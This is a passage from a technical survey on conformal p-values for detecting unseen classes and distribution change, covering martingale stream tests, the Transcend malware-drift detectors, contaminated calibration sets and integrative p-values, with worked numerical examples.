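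The networks were *more* confident about bobcats than about the animals and objects they had learned, so a detector that flags individual images with small p-values would do worse than chance on them. The batch test still succeeds because it also detects p-values that are too large, which put the curve below the diagonal. When Sun and Lampert tried to pick out the bobcats from batches that mixed them with ordinary photographs, selecting the ten least confident images did worse than random selection. They did better by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into equal bins and taking images from the fullest one, since known-class images should fill all bins equally.

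Batches that contain only one unseen class are an easy case. If only a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch is unseen, the expected curve moves by at most $\varepsilon$, even with a perfect score. The 1% threshold for a batch of 1,000 is 0.051, so the test is unlikely to detect unseen examples if they make up 2% of the batch. Counting very small p-values works much better when the score separates the classes well. Ten unseen examples with p-values near zero would raise the expected number of p-values below 0.001 from one to eleven.

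An alarm doesn't identify its cause either. Sun and Lampert's test also reacts to blurred images, dead pixels and wrong exposure. The 2019 article adds the example of a shop where customers suddenly buy only the cheap products. No detector of individual outliers could catch this change, because every item is familiar and the only difference is that some expected items are missing.

### Testing a stream for change

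A monitor that tests one batch after another at the 1% level raises a false alarm about once every hundred batches. Vovk and colleagues developed a method that lets the user check the results after every example and still limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

The first step is to compute each p-value by ranking the new example among all earlier ones, breaking ties at random, and then to add that example to the comparison group for the next one. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit a 2002 paper by Vovk with the result that these online p-values are independent if the examples are exchangeable, so they avoid the correlation caused by a fixed calibration set. They are independent because the latest score is equally likely to take any rank among all scores so far, whatever the order of the earlier ones.

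The second step, in the words of *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), is to "gamble against the uniform distribution" of the p-values. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before each example, the gambler chooses a non-negative betting function $f$ whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, and the capital is then multiplied by $f(p)$:

$$C_t=C_{t-1}\,f_t(p_t).$$

If the p-value is uniform, the expected multiplier is 1, so the capital is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. The probability of ever raising a false alarm at a capital of 100 is therefore at most 1%, no matter how long the stream runs.

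A simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 if $p\le 0.5$ and by 0.5 otherwise. Suppose the scores rise by about half a standard deviation, so that 70% of p-values fall at or below 0.5. The logarithm of the capital then grows on average by

$$0.7\log 1.5+0.3\log 0.5\approx 0.076$$

per example, and the capital reaches 100 after about 61 examples. A 5% test of individual examples would flag only about 13% of them.

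This bet is too crude for real use. While the stream is unchanged, half the p-values fall on each side of 0.5, and the capital shrinks to less than a millionth of its starting value after 100 examples. If a change came later, the gambler would have to win back this loss before an alarm could be raised. One remedy is to divide the starting capital among many gamblers who begin betting at different times, which keeps the combined game fair. A change also becomes harder to detect as time passes, because the new examples join the comparison group and gradually make later ones look normal. The gambler has to win before that happens, which is easier with a long history of examples from before the change.

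The guarantee holds only if the gambler sees nothing but the p-values. *Testing randomness* (2019) explains that a martingale that uses the observations themselves must be constant if it is to stay fair under every exchangeable distribution. *Betting on Moments* (2026) gives the same reason for building its bets from p-values alone. The restriction arises from calibration noise. Given the earlier scores, the next p-value follows the uneven distribution $F$, and it is uniform only on average over those scores. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) points out that the stopping rule must also depend only on the p-values, so an engineer who stops the test because the raw images look odd loses the guarantee.

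According to the same paper, Vovk's approach is particularly powerful for detecting change points, where the distribution of the data switches. It is not a test for unseen classes as such. If the comparison group starts empty and an unseen class has made up 5% of the stream since the first example, the stream is exchangeable and the capital has no tendency to grow. If the comparison group instead starts with calibration examples from known classes, the arrival of the unseen class is a change that the gambler can profit from.

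## Unseen malware families and tuned p-value thresholds

Malware classifiers face both unseen classes and changes in known ones, because criminals release new malware families (groups of related malicious programs) and rewrite old ones to escape detection. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, used conformal p-values to detect that a classifier is becoming outdated before its performance drops. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, reduced the computation the method needs and tested it on less artificial data. They called their version Transcendent. Both systems withhold a prediction when its p-value is too small, so that an analyst can examine the program. They tune their thresholds to make the remaining predictions accurate, rather than having the user choose a type-I error $\alpha$.

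### Credibility and confidence

The classifier first predicts a class $\hat y$. Its credibility is the p-value for that class, and its confidence is one minus the largest p-value among the other classes:

$$\text{credibility}=p_{\hat y}(x),\qquad \text{confidence}=1-\max_{k\ne\hat y}p_k(x).$$

If the predicted class has a p-value of 0.32 and the only other class has 0.08, the credibility is 0.32 and the confidence is 0.92.

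An example from an unseen family should fit no class, so all its p-values should be small. It then has low credibility but *high* confidence, which makes confidence a poor warning on its own. *Prom*, a tool for code-analysis models described in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025), redefines confidence, perhaps partly for this reason. Its default formula is $\exp(-(m-1)^2/18)$, where $m$ is the number of labels in the prediction set. An empty set and a set of two labels both get 0.946, so this value doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar example from an ambiguous one.

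The p-value formula in Barbero and colleagues omits the 1 that the standard conformal formula adds to both the numerator and the denominator. With 19 calibration examples in a class, on average one genuine member in twenty then gets $p=0$ and is rejected at any positive threshold. With thousands of examples, the omission hardly matters.

Their interpretation of the p-value is a bigger problem. Their null hypothesis is that the example is drifting, meaning it no longer resembles the training data, and they accept this null when the p-value is small. They also interpret low credibility as a high probability of drift. But the formula controls errors only under the opposite null, that the example belongs to the class. *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* (Jordaney, 2019) states the null this way. If nothing has drifted, about 2% of a class's examples still have p-values of 0.02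 or less, even though their probability of drift is zero.

### Tuning a threshold for each class

To calibrate, Transcend predicts the class of each calibration example with a model that did not train on it and computes the prediction's credibility. It then uses the true labels to search for a credibility threshold $\tau_k$ for each class $k$ that separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. At test time, it rejects a prediction $\hat y$ when its credibility $p_{\hat y}(x)$ is below $\tau_{\hat y}$.

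In the original version, the user fixes either the accuracy of the kept predictions or the share of predictions to keep, and a grid search finds the thresholds that maximise the other. Barbero and colleagues maximise the F1 score of the kept predictions while rejecting less than 15% of all predictions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of malware alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of malware that the classifier catches. They also replace the grid search with random search, which reaches the same F1 of 0.99 in 10,000 trials instead of 1,317,520.

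Tuning needs a limit on the number of rejections, because any detector can achieve a high F1 by keeping only a few easy predictions. The limit should reflect how many programs the analysts can examine. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day. On their data, a 15% limit comes to about 20 a day. A company with less capacity can instead minimise rejections while requiring an F1 of at least 0.8. In their test, this kept rejections below 10% even as the malware changed, but with more errors among the kept predictions.

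They also argue that conformal prediction's guarantee is of little use here, because evolving malware violates exchangeability. Their comparison with CP-Reject, an earlier method that relies on the guarantee, supports this. CP-Reject could not separate good predictions from bad ones on Android apps that changed over several years, but it did much better on PDF files collected over five weeks. This is a good argument against trusting a nominal $\alpha$ for malware, but a weaker one for benign software, which changed much less in their data.

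### Cheaper calibration

The original Transcend trains a new classifier for every training example. Transcendent offers three alternatives, with these computing times on the main Android dataset:

| Calibration | What the model leaves out | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One example at a time | 1.9 years (estimate) |
| Approximate | A tenth of the data at a time | 46 hours |
| Inductive | One calibration set | 11.5 hours |
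| Cross-conformal | Each tenth in turn, with a vote among ten models | About 36 hours |

The versions that need less computation seem to lose little accuracy. On a sample of Windows programs small enough for the original method, F1 on the kept predictions averaged 0.97 for both the original and approximate versions, 0.94 for the inductive version and 1.00 for the cross-conformal version.

The four versions don't have the same statistical guarantees. The inductive version is split conformal prediction, so the usual proof applies to each class once the missing 1s are restored to the p-value formula. The original and approximate versions score a new example with a model trained on all the data but score each calibration example with a model trained without it, so the scores are only roughly exchangeable.

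The cross-conformal version rejects a prediction when at least five of the ten models reject it. If each model rejects genuine members of a class with probability at most $\tau$, the expected number of rejections is at most $10\tau$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of five or more is at most $10\tau/5=2\tau$, so the vote can have up to twice the error rate of a single model.

### A family left out of training

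Jordaney tested detection of an unseen family on data from a Microsoft malware classification contest. He removed the Tracur family (751 programs) from training, which left seven families with 10,075 programs in total. A program's nonconformity score for a family was the negative of the probability that an ensemble of decision trees assigned to that family.

The p-values of the Tracur programs were all close to zero, while some of their class probabilities exceeded 0.5. Each program from a known family had a high p-value for only one family. The p-values and the probabilities come from the same trees, so the improvement comes from comparing programs with calibration examples.

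The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one held-out family, Tracur. If families were exchangeable and we had measured the detection rate on $k$ held-out ones, the next family would be harder to detect than all of them with probability up to $1/(k+1)$. For $k = 1$, this bound is one half. Leaving out each of the eight families in turn would give a much better idea of how detection rates vary between families.

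### Android apps from later years

The other experiment in Jordaney's thesis used Drebin, a linear classifier for Android apps, trained on apps from 2010 to 2012. The test set had 4,500 benign and 4,500 malicious apps from a second collection, Marvin, which runs to 2014. Without rejection, the classifier caught only 36% of the malware. The tuned thresholds gave these counts:

| True class | Kept, labelled benign | Kept, labelled malicious | Rejected |
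|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,257 | 2 | 241 |
| Malicious | 504 | 1,610 | 2,386 |

Transcend rejected 29% of the apps, and recall on the rest rose to 76%. The classifier had labelled every rejected app benign. The rejected apps included 83% of the malware that the classifier had missed and 5.4% of the benign apps. (The thesis also reports that precision rose from 0.61 to 0.89 for malware, but according to the counts, these figures are for the benign label.) When Jordaney added the rejected apps to the training data with their correct labels, recall on a new batch reached 94%, though false alarms rose from 2 to 87 per 4,500 benign apps.

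Barbero and colleagues suspected that the 2017 experiment had made drift too easy to detect by joining two collections. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was 697 between that experiment's training and test malware. It averaged 190 in their own dataset of 259,235 apps from a single repository, about 10% of them malicious. They trained and calibrated on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following 48 months. The table shows F1 averaged over those months.

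| Calibration | No rejection | Kept, using credibility | Kept, using credibility and confidence | Kept, using class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Inductive | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

The rejection rate began near the 15% used in tuning and rose each year. On average, 26 apps were rejected a day, roughly 19% of the dataset's daily average of 142. With the approximate and inductive versions, F1 on the kept apps stayed above 0.8 for two years, whereas the classifier without rejection became worse than random in less than a year.

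The claim that these two versions rejected only misclassified apps rests on an F1 of zero among the rejected apps, which is not enough to establish it. F1 ignores benign apps that the classifier correctly labels benign, so a zero means only that the classifier detected none of the rejected malware. In the Marvin table, the rejected apps also have an F1 of zero, yet the classifier labeled 241 of them correctly.

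Two 2025 papers extend these tests. *DRMD* trains a malware detector by reinforcement learning and uses Transcendent's dataset among others. Its F1 over time was on average 5.2 points higher than its baselines' without rejection and 14.5 points higher with rejection, though the second figure varied widely between settings (±12.9). *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* evaluates four Transcendent configurations and ten other classifiers on Android apps over 30 months, ending in December 2024. It sets a monthly quota of 50 to 400 rejections and checks whether each method keeps to it under drift. This check is sensible because Transcendent's own rejection rate rose above the level used in tuning.

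### The type-I error of a tuned threshold

Transcend tests whether an app belongs to the class that the classifier predicted. If the classifier labels malware from a known class as benign, Transcend is right to reject that prediction. In open-set classification, the same rejection is a type-I error because the app belongs to a known class. A high F1 score on the apps Transcend keeps is therefore weak evidence of how often it sends apps from known classes to analysts.

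The tuning limit roughly indicates how high the type-I error rate can be. All the calibration apps come from known classes, so every rejection among them is a type-I error in the open-set sense. Limiting rejections to 15% therefore allows a type-I error rate of nearly 15%, nearly three times the customary 5%. The limit also applies to malware and benign apps combined, so if 10% of the apps were malware, the detector could reject half of all malware and 11% of benign apps and still stay within it.

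Each threshold $\tau_k$ can also be read as an error rate, because about a fraction $\tau_k$ of class $k$'s calibration examples have p-values below it, whatever the search optimised. Jordaney also tried setting the thresholds at the first quartile of the p-values of correctly classified examples, so that about a quarter of such examples are rejected. On the Marvin apps, these thresholds rejected 35% of the benign ones, all of them correctly labelled.

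Such readings are only approximate, as with any tuning on the calibration set. Measuring the type-I error requires counting rejections in each class on fresh labelled examples from the same period. Apps from later months are unsuitable because their rejections could reflect either tuning or drift. A user who needs a stated error rate could instead apply the largest-p-value rule at a fixed $\alpha$ and measure the resulting workload and F1, though the guarantee would no longer hold once the classes changed.

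### New families and altered old ones

The Android experiments have only two classes, so a new malware family counts as a change within a known class. Barbero and colleagues found that rejections of malware rose as the classifier's performance fell, while rejections of benign apps stayed fairly stable. This suggests that the drift came from the malware, but the rejection counts don't show how much came from new families and how much from new versions of old ones.

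*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) studies changes within known families. It describes work by Chow and colleagues that identified which families contributed most to the drift in Transcend's data. It also cites a 2012 study that found no significant drift within families, but that study covered few families and used only features visible without running the programs. How quickly a family's p-values stop being uniform probably depends on the family and the features.

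A packer compresses or encrypts a program's code, which can make a known program look new even though it does the same thing. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025), the F1 of a classifier trained on ordinary Windows programs fell to 72% on packed ones. The paper uses the uncertainty of an ensemble of neural networks as the nonconformity score. A high nonconformity score on a packed program may mean that the malware family is new or that the packing is new.

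Programs from altered known families can outnumber those from new families among a test's rejections. Suppose that 1,000 programs include 10 from a new family, and a test at the 5% level rejects 8 of them. Another 200 come from known families whose normally distributed scores have risen by one standard deviation, so the test rejects 26% of them, or 52. The remaining 790 are unchanged and produce about 40 rejections. Only 8 of the 100 rejected programs belong to the new family. Analysts may want to see the altered programs too, but the classifier needs retraining on those under their existing labels, not a new one.

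Martingales can monitor a stream for change, but Jordaney objects that, as used in earlier work on drift, they need true labels and ignore the p-values for the wrong classes. Those p-values matter because malware written to resemble benign software tends to get a high p-value for the benign class.

### An attacker chooses the alternative

The detector's power against an unseen family depends on the programs that malware writers produce, possibly to evade the detector. If an attacker finds one working program that the detector accepts and releases many copies with the same features, the detector accepts all of them. Its power against this family is then zero, while its type-I error on unchanged classes stays the same.

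The score used with Drebin makes this possible. It is the negative of the distance from the boundary between the two classes, so only apps close to the boundary look strange. A malicious app far inside the benign region gets high credibility, however little it resembles any app in the training data. In the Marvin test, 504 malicious apps were classified as benign and passed the threshold, and an attacker could copy them.

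The 83% rejection rate for missed malware in that test and the near-zero p-values for Tracur therefore describe past malware and don't guarantee a minimum detection rate for the next family. The $1/(k+1)$ calculation also fails because it assumes that families are exchangeable, while a malware author can learn from which earlier programs were caught. BCOPS could relearn its score from each new batch of network traffic, but Transcend's score stays fixed until somebody retrains the classifier.

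Raising the threshold helps only against programs whose p-values fall below the new value, and it also rejects more benign software. Features that are hard for malware authors to change offer better protection. Jordaney notes that a small modification may be enough to escape a superficial detector, but that an author must change more to escape a detector that recognises the malware's core behaviour.

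Analysts can also label a random sample of the *accepted* programs. If a new family makes up 1% of them, a sample of 80 contains at least one member of the family with probability $1-0.99^{80}\approx 55\%$. Over a week of daily samples, that probability rises above 99%. The analysts still have to recognise the program as malicious, but the attacker can't avoid the sample by lowering the nonconformity score.

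## Outliers in the reference data

If a detector accepts a malicious program as benign and nobody notices, the program may be labeled benign in the next calibration set. Large calibration sets often contain a few such hidden outliers, which are examples from outside the known classes that carry a known-class label. Particle physicists face the same problem. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* considers calibration data that should contain only background events but also contain some signal.

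### Fifty hidden outliers among a thousand examples

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 calibration examples are hidden outliers, that they score above every genuine known-class example (or inlier), and that new outliers score like them. A test at the 1% level flags a new example only if at most nine calibration scores are as large as its own. An inlier has at least 50 calibration scores above it, so its p-value is at least 51/1001, or about 0.051, and the test never flags it. A new outlier is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 51st among the outliers, and the test flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, so the power is 10/51, or about 20%. If the calibration set contained only the 950 inliers, every new outlier would get a p-value of 1/951, and the power would be 100%.

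The inliers' p-values are far from uniform, since none lies below 0.051. At the 1% level the test therefore flags no inliers, and the type-I error guarantee still holds. The hidden outliers do reduce power, by an amount that depends on how $\alpha$ compares with their share of the reference data. At the 5% level the same test catches 50 in 51 new outliers, and at 10% it catches all of them and flags about 5.3% of inliers.

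### When contamination makes the test conservative

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out when contamination has this effect. A counting argument gives the type-I error exactly. Let $h$ of the $n$ calibration examples be hidden outliers, write $l=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$, and assume no ties. Sort the calibration scores together with the score of a new inlier. The test flags the new example when it is among the $l$ largest. If $N$ of those $l$ places belong to hidden outliers, inliers hold the other $l-N$. The new example is equally likely to be any of the $n-h+1$ inliers, so

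$$P(p\le\alpha)=\frac{l-E[N]}{n-h+1}.$$

In the example, hidden outliers hold all ten top places and the error is zero. If they scored like inliers, they would hold a proportional share and the error would be $l/(n+1)$, as for a clean calibration set. The test is conservative whenever they hold more than that share.

Bashari and colleagues state the result as a bound. Let $\hat Q$ be the score that a new example must exceed to be flagged, and $\hat F(\hat Q)$ the share of hidden outliers at or below it. Then

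$$P(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha-\frac{h}{n-h+1}\Big(1-\alpha-E\big[\hat F(\hat Q)\big]\Big).$$

The bracket is positive if, on average, more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the hidden outliers lie beyond the cut-off. Bashari and colleagues expect this to hold for any reasonably accurate score, unless someone chose the outliers to defeat it. They also point to earlier work on classifiers with noisy labels, where the same conservative behaviour often appeared. For instance, mislabelled 5s among the calibration 3s usually look strange for a 3, so they take up the top places.

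The physics paper has a shorter proof under the stronger condition that outlier scores are stochastically larger than inlier scores. Each score in the contaminated set can then be paired with an equal or smaller score from a clean set. Replacing the clean set with the contaminated one therefore raises the p-value or leaves it unchanged, at every level at once. According to the paper, this argument fails if the leaked outliers have low scores, if the contamination is adversarial, or if it affects the training of the score.

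For low-scoring outliers, the failure is mild when contamination is light. $N$ can't be negative, so the type-I error is at most

$$\frac{l}{n-h+1}\le\alpha\,\frac{n+1}{n-h+1}.$$

If all 50 hidden outliers scored *below* every inlier, a 1% test would have an error rate of 1.05%. The image networks that assigned higher confidence to bobcats than to the animals they were trained on would produce roughly this kind of contamination. The error rate would double only if about half the calibration set were outliers.

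Outliers in the training data can make the model score outliers as normal, but they can't push the error above this limit as long as the score is fixed before calibration. Bashari and colleagues contaminated the training and calibration sets at the same rate, and their model separated outliers from inliers less well as the rate rose.

### Deleting the highest scores

Deleting the calibration examples with the highest scores, which Bashari and colleagues call Naive-Trim, can make the test flag too many inliers. Deleting the top 50 would work perfectly in the example above because the two groups don't overlap, but usually they do. If the top 50 contains 30 outliers and 20 inliers, deletion removes the 20 highest-scoring inliers from the comparison, though new inliers will sometimes score that high. If the 20 remaining outliers score too low to matter, the 1% test flags a new inlier that ranks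 among the top 29 of 951 inliers, counting itself, so its error rate is about 3%.

Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, explains the problem as one of conditioning. The remaining calibration examples have all passed a filter that new examples have not, so the two groups are no longer exchangeable even if every outlier is gone. Wang writes about prediction sets, but the analysis carries over to p-values. Suppose the filter keeps a share $p_c$ of the inliers and a share $p_d$ of the outliers. It changes the contamination rate from $\varepsilon$ to

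$$\tilde\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon p_d}{(1-\varepsilon)p_c+\varepsilon p_d}.$$

A filter that keeps 98% of inliers and 20% of outliers reduces contamination from 5% to about 1.1%. If it kept the same share of both, contamination would stay at 5%.

The filter also distorts the inlier scores. Let $K=1$ if the filter keeps an example and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be its nonconformity score. Among inliers, the share of scores at or below $t$ changes by

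$$P(S\le t\mid K=1)-P(S\le t)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbf 1\{S\le t\},K\big)}{p_c}.$$

The change is zero if, among inliers, the filter's decision is independent of the nonconformity score. Naive-Trim filters on the nonconformity score itself, which makes the change as large as it can be. At the filter's own threshold, the change equals the share of inliers removed. A filter based on other information, such as one that drops every file from an unreliable source, does less harm, provided that the inliers from that source are no stranger than the rest.

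### Removing only confirmed outliers

Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, which uses a limited number of annotations to avoid deleting inliers.

1. Compute the nonconformity scores of all $n$ calibration examples.
2. Have an expert annotate the $m$ examples with the highest scores.
3. Remove those that the expert confirms as outliers, and keep all the others.
4. Compute p-values for new examples from the remaining calibration set in the usual way.

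In the running example, with $\alpha=1\%$, annotation has the following effect.

| Annotations | Hidden outliers left | New outliers flagged | Inliers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 40 | 37% | 0% |
| 20 | 30 | 57% | 0% |
| 40 | 10 | 96% | 0% |
| 50 | 0 | 100% | 0.95% |

Having an expert annotate 5% of the calibration set restores all the lost power, because the score selects the outliers for annotation. With a weaker score, the expert would annotate some inliers, and some outliers would remain in the calibration set.

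The guarantee needs its own proof because the expert sees the labels of only the highest-scoring examples. Let $\hat h$ be the number of outliers left after cleaning, and let $\hat F$ and $\hat Q$ now refer to the cleaned set. Bashari and colleagues prove that if $m\le\alpha(n+1)$,

$$P(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha+\frac{1}{n-h+1}-E\left[\frac{\hat h}{n-h+1}\Big(1-\alpha-\hat F(\hat Q)\Big)\right].$$

The middle term adds about 0.1 percentage points when there are 950 inliers. The last term lowers the bound if the remaining outliers tend to score high.

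At the 1% level with 1,000 calibration examples, this theorem covers only ten annotations, but the earlier counting argument extends to any number. Label-Trim never removes an inlier, so if it flags a new example, at most $\alpha(n+1)-1$ calibration inliers score at least as high. The example's p-value against the inliers alone is then at most $\alpha(n+1)/(n-h+1)$. A new inlier has a p-value this low with probability at most $\alpha(n+1)/(n-h+1)$, which is again 1.05% in the running example. This bound depends on correct annotation. An expert who mistakes strange inliers for outliers and removes them reintroduces the bias of Naive-Trim.

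### Experiments with contaminated calibration sets

On the Shuttle data, Bashari and colleagues used an isolation forest with a target type-I error of 2% and averaged the results over 100 random splits. With 3% contamination, annotating 40 to 50 points gave almost the same power as a completely clean calibration set. Annotation budgets above 50 violated the condition of their theorem, but the type-I error stayed within 2%. They attribute this to the outliers not being adversarial and to a suitable detection model, but we would expect roughly the same result without either, based on the counting argument.

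They also tried annotating a random sample of calibration examples and keeping only the inliers, which gave a clean but tiny calibration set. With 50 annotations, this set had less power than the full contaminated set. With fewer than 45, it had no power at all, because the smallest possible p-value was above 2%.

A second set of experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs as inliers and images from six other collections, one collection at a time, as outliers. The table gives averages over the six at a nominal level of 1%, with 50 annotations for Label-Trim. Power is relative to the untreated contaminated set.

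| Calibration set | Type-I error, 1% contamination | Relative power | Type-I error, 5% contamination | Relative power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.8% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Naive-Trim | 1.7% | 1.66 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.8% | 1.79 |

Naive-Trim detects the most outliers, but it raises up to 3.6 times as many false alarms as the user allowed. Label-Trim recovers all of the lost power at 1% contamination and most of it at 5%. There is less to recover at a nominal level of 3%, where the relative power with 5% contamination is 1.22 for Label-Trim and 1.45 for the fully clean set. Relative power is a ratio, so a value of 1.79 could mean a rise from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 90%.

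### Integrative p-values from labelled outliers

Label-Trim discards the outliers it confirms, although they contain information about what future outliers may look like. Banks, for example, have records of confirmed fraud, and hospitals have scans of rare tumours. *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* (Liang, Sesia and Sun, 2022) proposed a way to use such examples without losing the type-I error guarantee. The journal version is *Integrative conformal p-values for out-of-distribution testing with labelled outliers* (2024).

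The simplest approach is to train a binary classifier to distinguish inliers from labelled outliers and use its output as the nonconformity score. The p-values are valid as long as the inliers used for calibration are held out from training. But Liang and colleagues found that this approach often works poorly when the inliers greatly outnumber the labelled outliers. A one-class model, which learns only from inliers, can then have more power even though it ignores the labelled outliers.

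Their method compares each example with both groups. It splits the inliers and the labelled outliers into training and calibration parts, with $n$ inliers and $n_1$ outliers for calibration. One model learns a score $s_0$ that is large for examples unlike the inliers, and another learns a score $s_1$ that is large for examples unlike the labelled outliers. With the new example as $X_{n+1}$, the two preliminary p-values of an example $x$ are

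$$u_0(x)=\frac{\#\{i\le n+1:s_0(X_i)\ge s_0(x)\}}{n+1},\qquad
u_1(x)=\frac{1+\#\{j:s_1(X_j)\ge s_1(x)\}}{n_1+1},$$

where $j$ runs over the calibration outliers. The method computes both for the new example *and* for every calibration inlier, and combines them into the ratio

$$r(x)=\frac{u_1(x)}{u_0(x)}.$$

A large ratio means that $x$ looks more like a known outlier than like an inlier. (Liang and colleagues use the inverse ratio, which reverses the order.) The final p-value ranks the new example's ratio among those of the calibration inliers:

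$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n:r(X_i)\ge r(X_{n+1})\}}{n+1}.$$

Here is a small example with 19 calibration inliers and nine calibration outliers.

| Example | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Inlier B | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| New example | 0.15 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Inlier C | 0.20 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| The other 16 inliers | 0.25 to 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.4 or less |

Compared with the inliers alone, the new example has a p-value of 0.15, because A and B are stranger than it is. But unlike A and B, the new example resembles the known outliers. It has the largest ratio, so its integrative p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, and a 5% test now flags it.

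The gain comes from the final ranking. Since $u_1$ is at most 1, the quotient $u_0/u_1$ (0.25 in the example) is never smaller than $u_0$. Using it directly as a p-value would be valid but would never flag anything that $u_0$ alone missed. Ranking the quotients brings the type-I error back up to the permitted level by flagging more examples that resemble known outliers.

### Why the integrative p-value is valid

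Under the null hypothesis, the new example is exchangeable with the calibration inliers. The formula for $u_0$ treats all $n+1$ of them alike, and the formula for $u_1$ compares each with the same labelled outliers. Swapping the new example with a calibration inlier would therefore swap their ratios and leave the others unchanged. This makes the $n+1$ ratios exchangeable, so the usual rank argument applies.

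The argument does not depend on any assumptions about the labelled outliers. They may be unrepresentative, out of date or all of one kind, and $u_1$ need not be a valid p-value. The type-I error concerns only inliers, so the guarantee holds even when future outliers look nothing like the labelled ones.

The same symmetry lets the user choose among many models. For $s_0$, Liang and colleagues pick the model with the largest difference in median score between the labelled calibration outliers and the calibration inliers pooled with the new example. Including the new example preserves the symmetry. The method can also reverse a score that gives outliers *lower* values than inliers, as every one-class model did in one of their simulations. They compared the integrative method with a naive rule that computes p-values for each model and keeps the model that flags the most test examples. With many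 models, the naive rule's false-alarm rate rose above the nominal 10%, while the integrative method's stayed within it.

### The measured gain in power

Liang and colleagues tested the integrative method on 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal. Hamsters and guinea pigs were the inliers, and the other eight animals were the outliers. They compared the method with two oracles that used ordinary conformal p-values. One oracle used the best of six one-class models for each setting, and the other used the best of six binary classifiers. Both choices relied on test results that a real user would not have. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the one-class oracle did relatively well when there were few labelled outliers, and the binary oracle did badly when inliers greatly outnumbered labelled outliers. The integrative method had fairly high power in every setting and sometimes beat both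 oracles.

On medical data about thyroid disease and mammograms, however, the binary oracle had more power than the integrative method. The integrative method's main benefit there is that users do not need to know in advance which type of model to choose.

Weighting by $u_1$ can also reduce power, because some outliers happen to look unlike the labelled ones and get a small $u_1$. A large-sample analysis by Liang and colleagues suggests that weighting helps when the average $u_1$ among inliers is below about $1/\log(n_1+1)$. This limit is 0.25 for 50 calibration outliers and 0.42 for ten. The user can estimate the average from labelled inliers. In simulations, weighting tended to help more when the average was small compared with the limit.

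The proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate doesn't extend to integrative p-values, although the rate stayed on target in the experiments. Liang and colleagues offer another procedure that provably controls the rate but sometimes has less power. They also offer a cross-validated version of integrative p-values that had more power with small data sets, but it requires retraining models for every new example.

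### When future outliers differ from the labelled ones

In the animal experiment, the test outliers were a random sample from the same eight animals as the labelled outliers, so the results measure power against familiar kinds of outlier. The ratio can reduce power against an unseen class. If the new example in the table had $u_1=0.1$ instead of 0.6, its ratio would be 0.67 and three inliers would have larger ratios. Its p-value would rise to 0.20, which is higher than the 0.15 it gets without the labelled outliers.

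The loss can be severe. Suppose inliers follow a standard normal distribution, labelled outliers follow a normal distribution centred at 2 with the same spread, and both calibration sets are very large. Let each score be the distance from the centre of its group. A 5% test based on $u_0$ alone flags values above 1.96 or below −1.96. The ratio $u_1/u_0$ increases with the observed value, so the integrative test flags only values above 1.645. Its power against outliers centred at 2 is 64%, compared with 52% for $u_0$. Against a new kind of outlier centred at −2, $u_0$ still has 52% power, but the integrative test has about 0.01%. Both tests have a type-I error of 5%.

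Liang and colleagues' experiments would have shown this risk if the test set had included species missing entirely from the labelled outliers. A user who expects both familiar and new outliers can divide the allowed type-I error between two tests, flagging an example if its integrative p-value is at most 4% or its ordinary p-value is at most 1%. By the union bound, the type-I error is still at most 5%. In the normal example, this rule flags 60% of the familiar outliers and 28% of the new ones.

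## Benchmark scores read as type-I error and power

Most papers on detecting unseen classes compare detectors by two scores, FPR95 and AUROC, and report neither type-I error nor power. They usually call the task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a broader term for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Both scores can be expressed in terms of power, but papers use the name FPR95 for two different quantities.

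### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, so its meaning depends on which examples count as positives. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, count known-class images as positives. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known-class images, and they report the share of unseen-class images that it also accepts. The detector flags the other 5% of known-class images, which gives

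$$\text{FPR95}=1-\text{power at }\alpha=5\%.$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) counts unseen-class examples as positives. Its threshold flags 95% of them, and its FPR95 is the share of known-class examples that the threshold also flags, which is the type-I error at 95% power. Lower FPR95 is better whether a paper counts unseen-class or known-class examples as positives, so a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which convention it uses.

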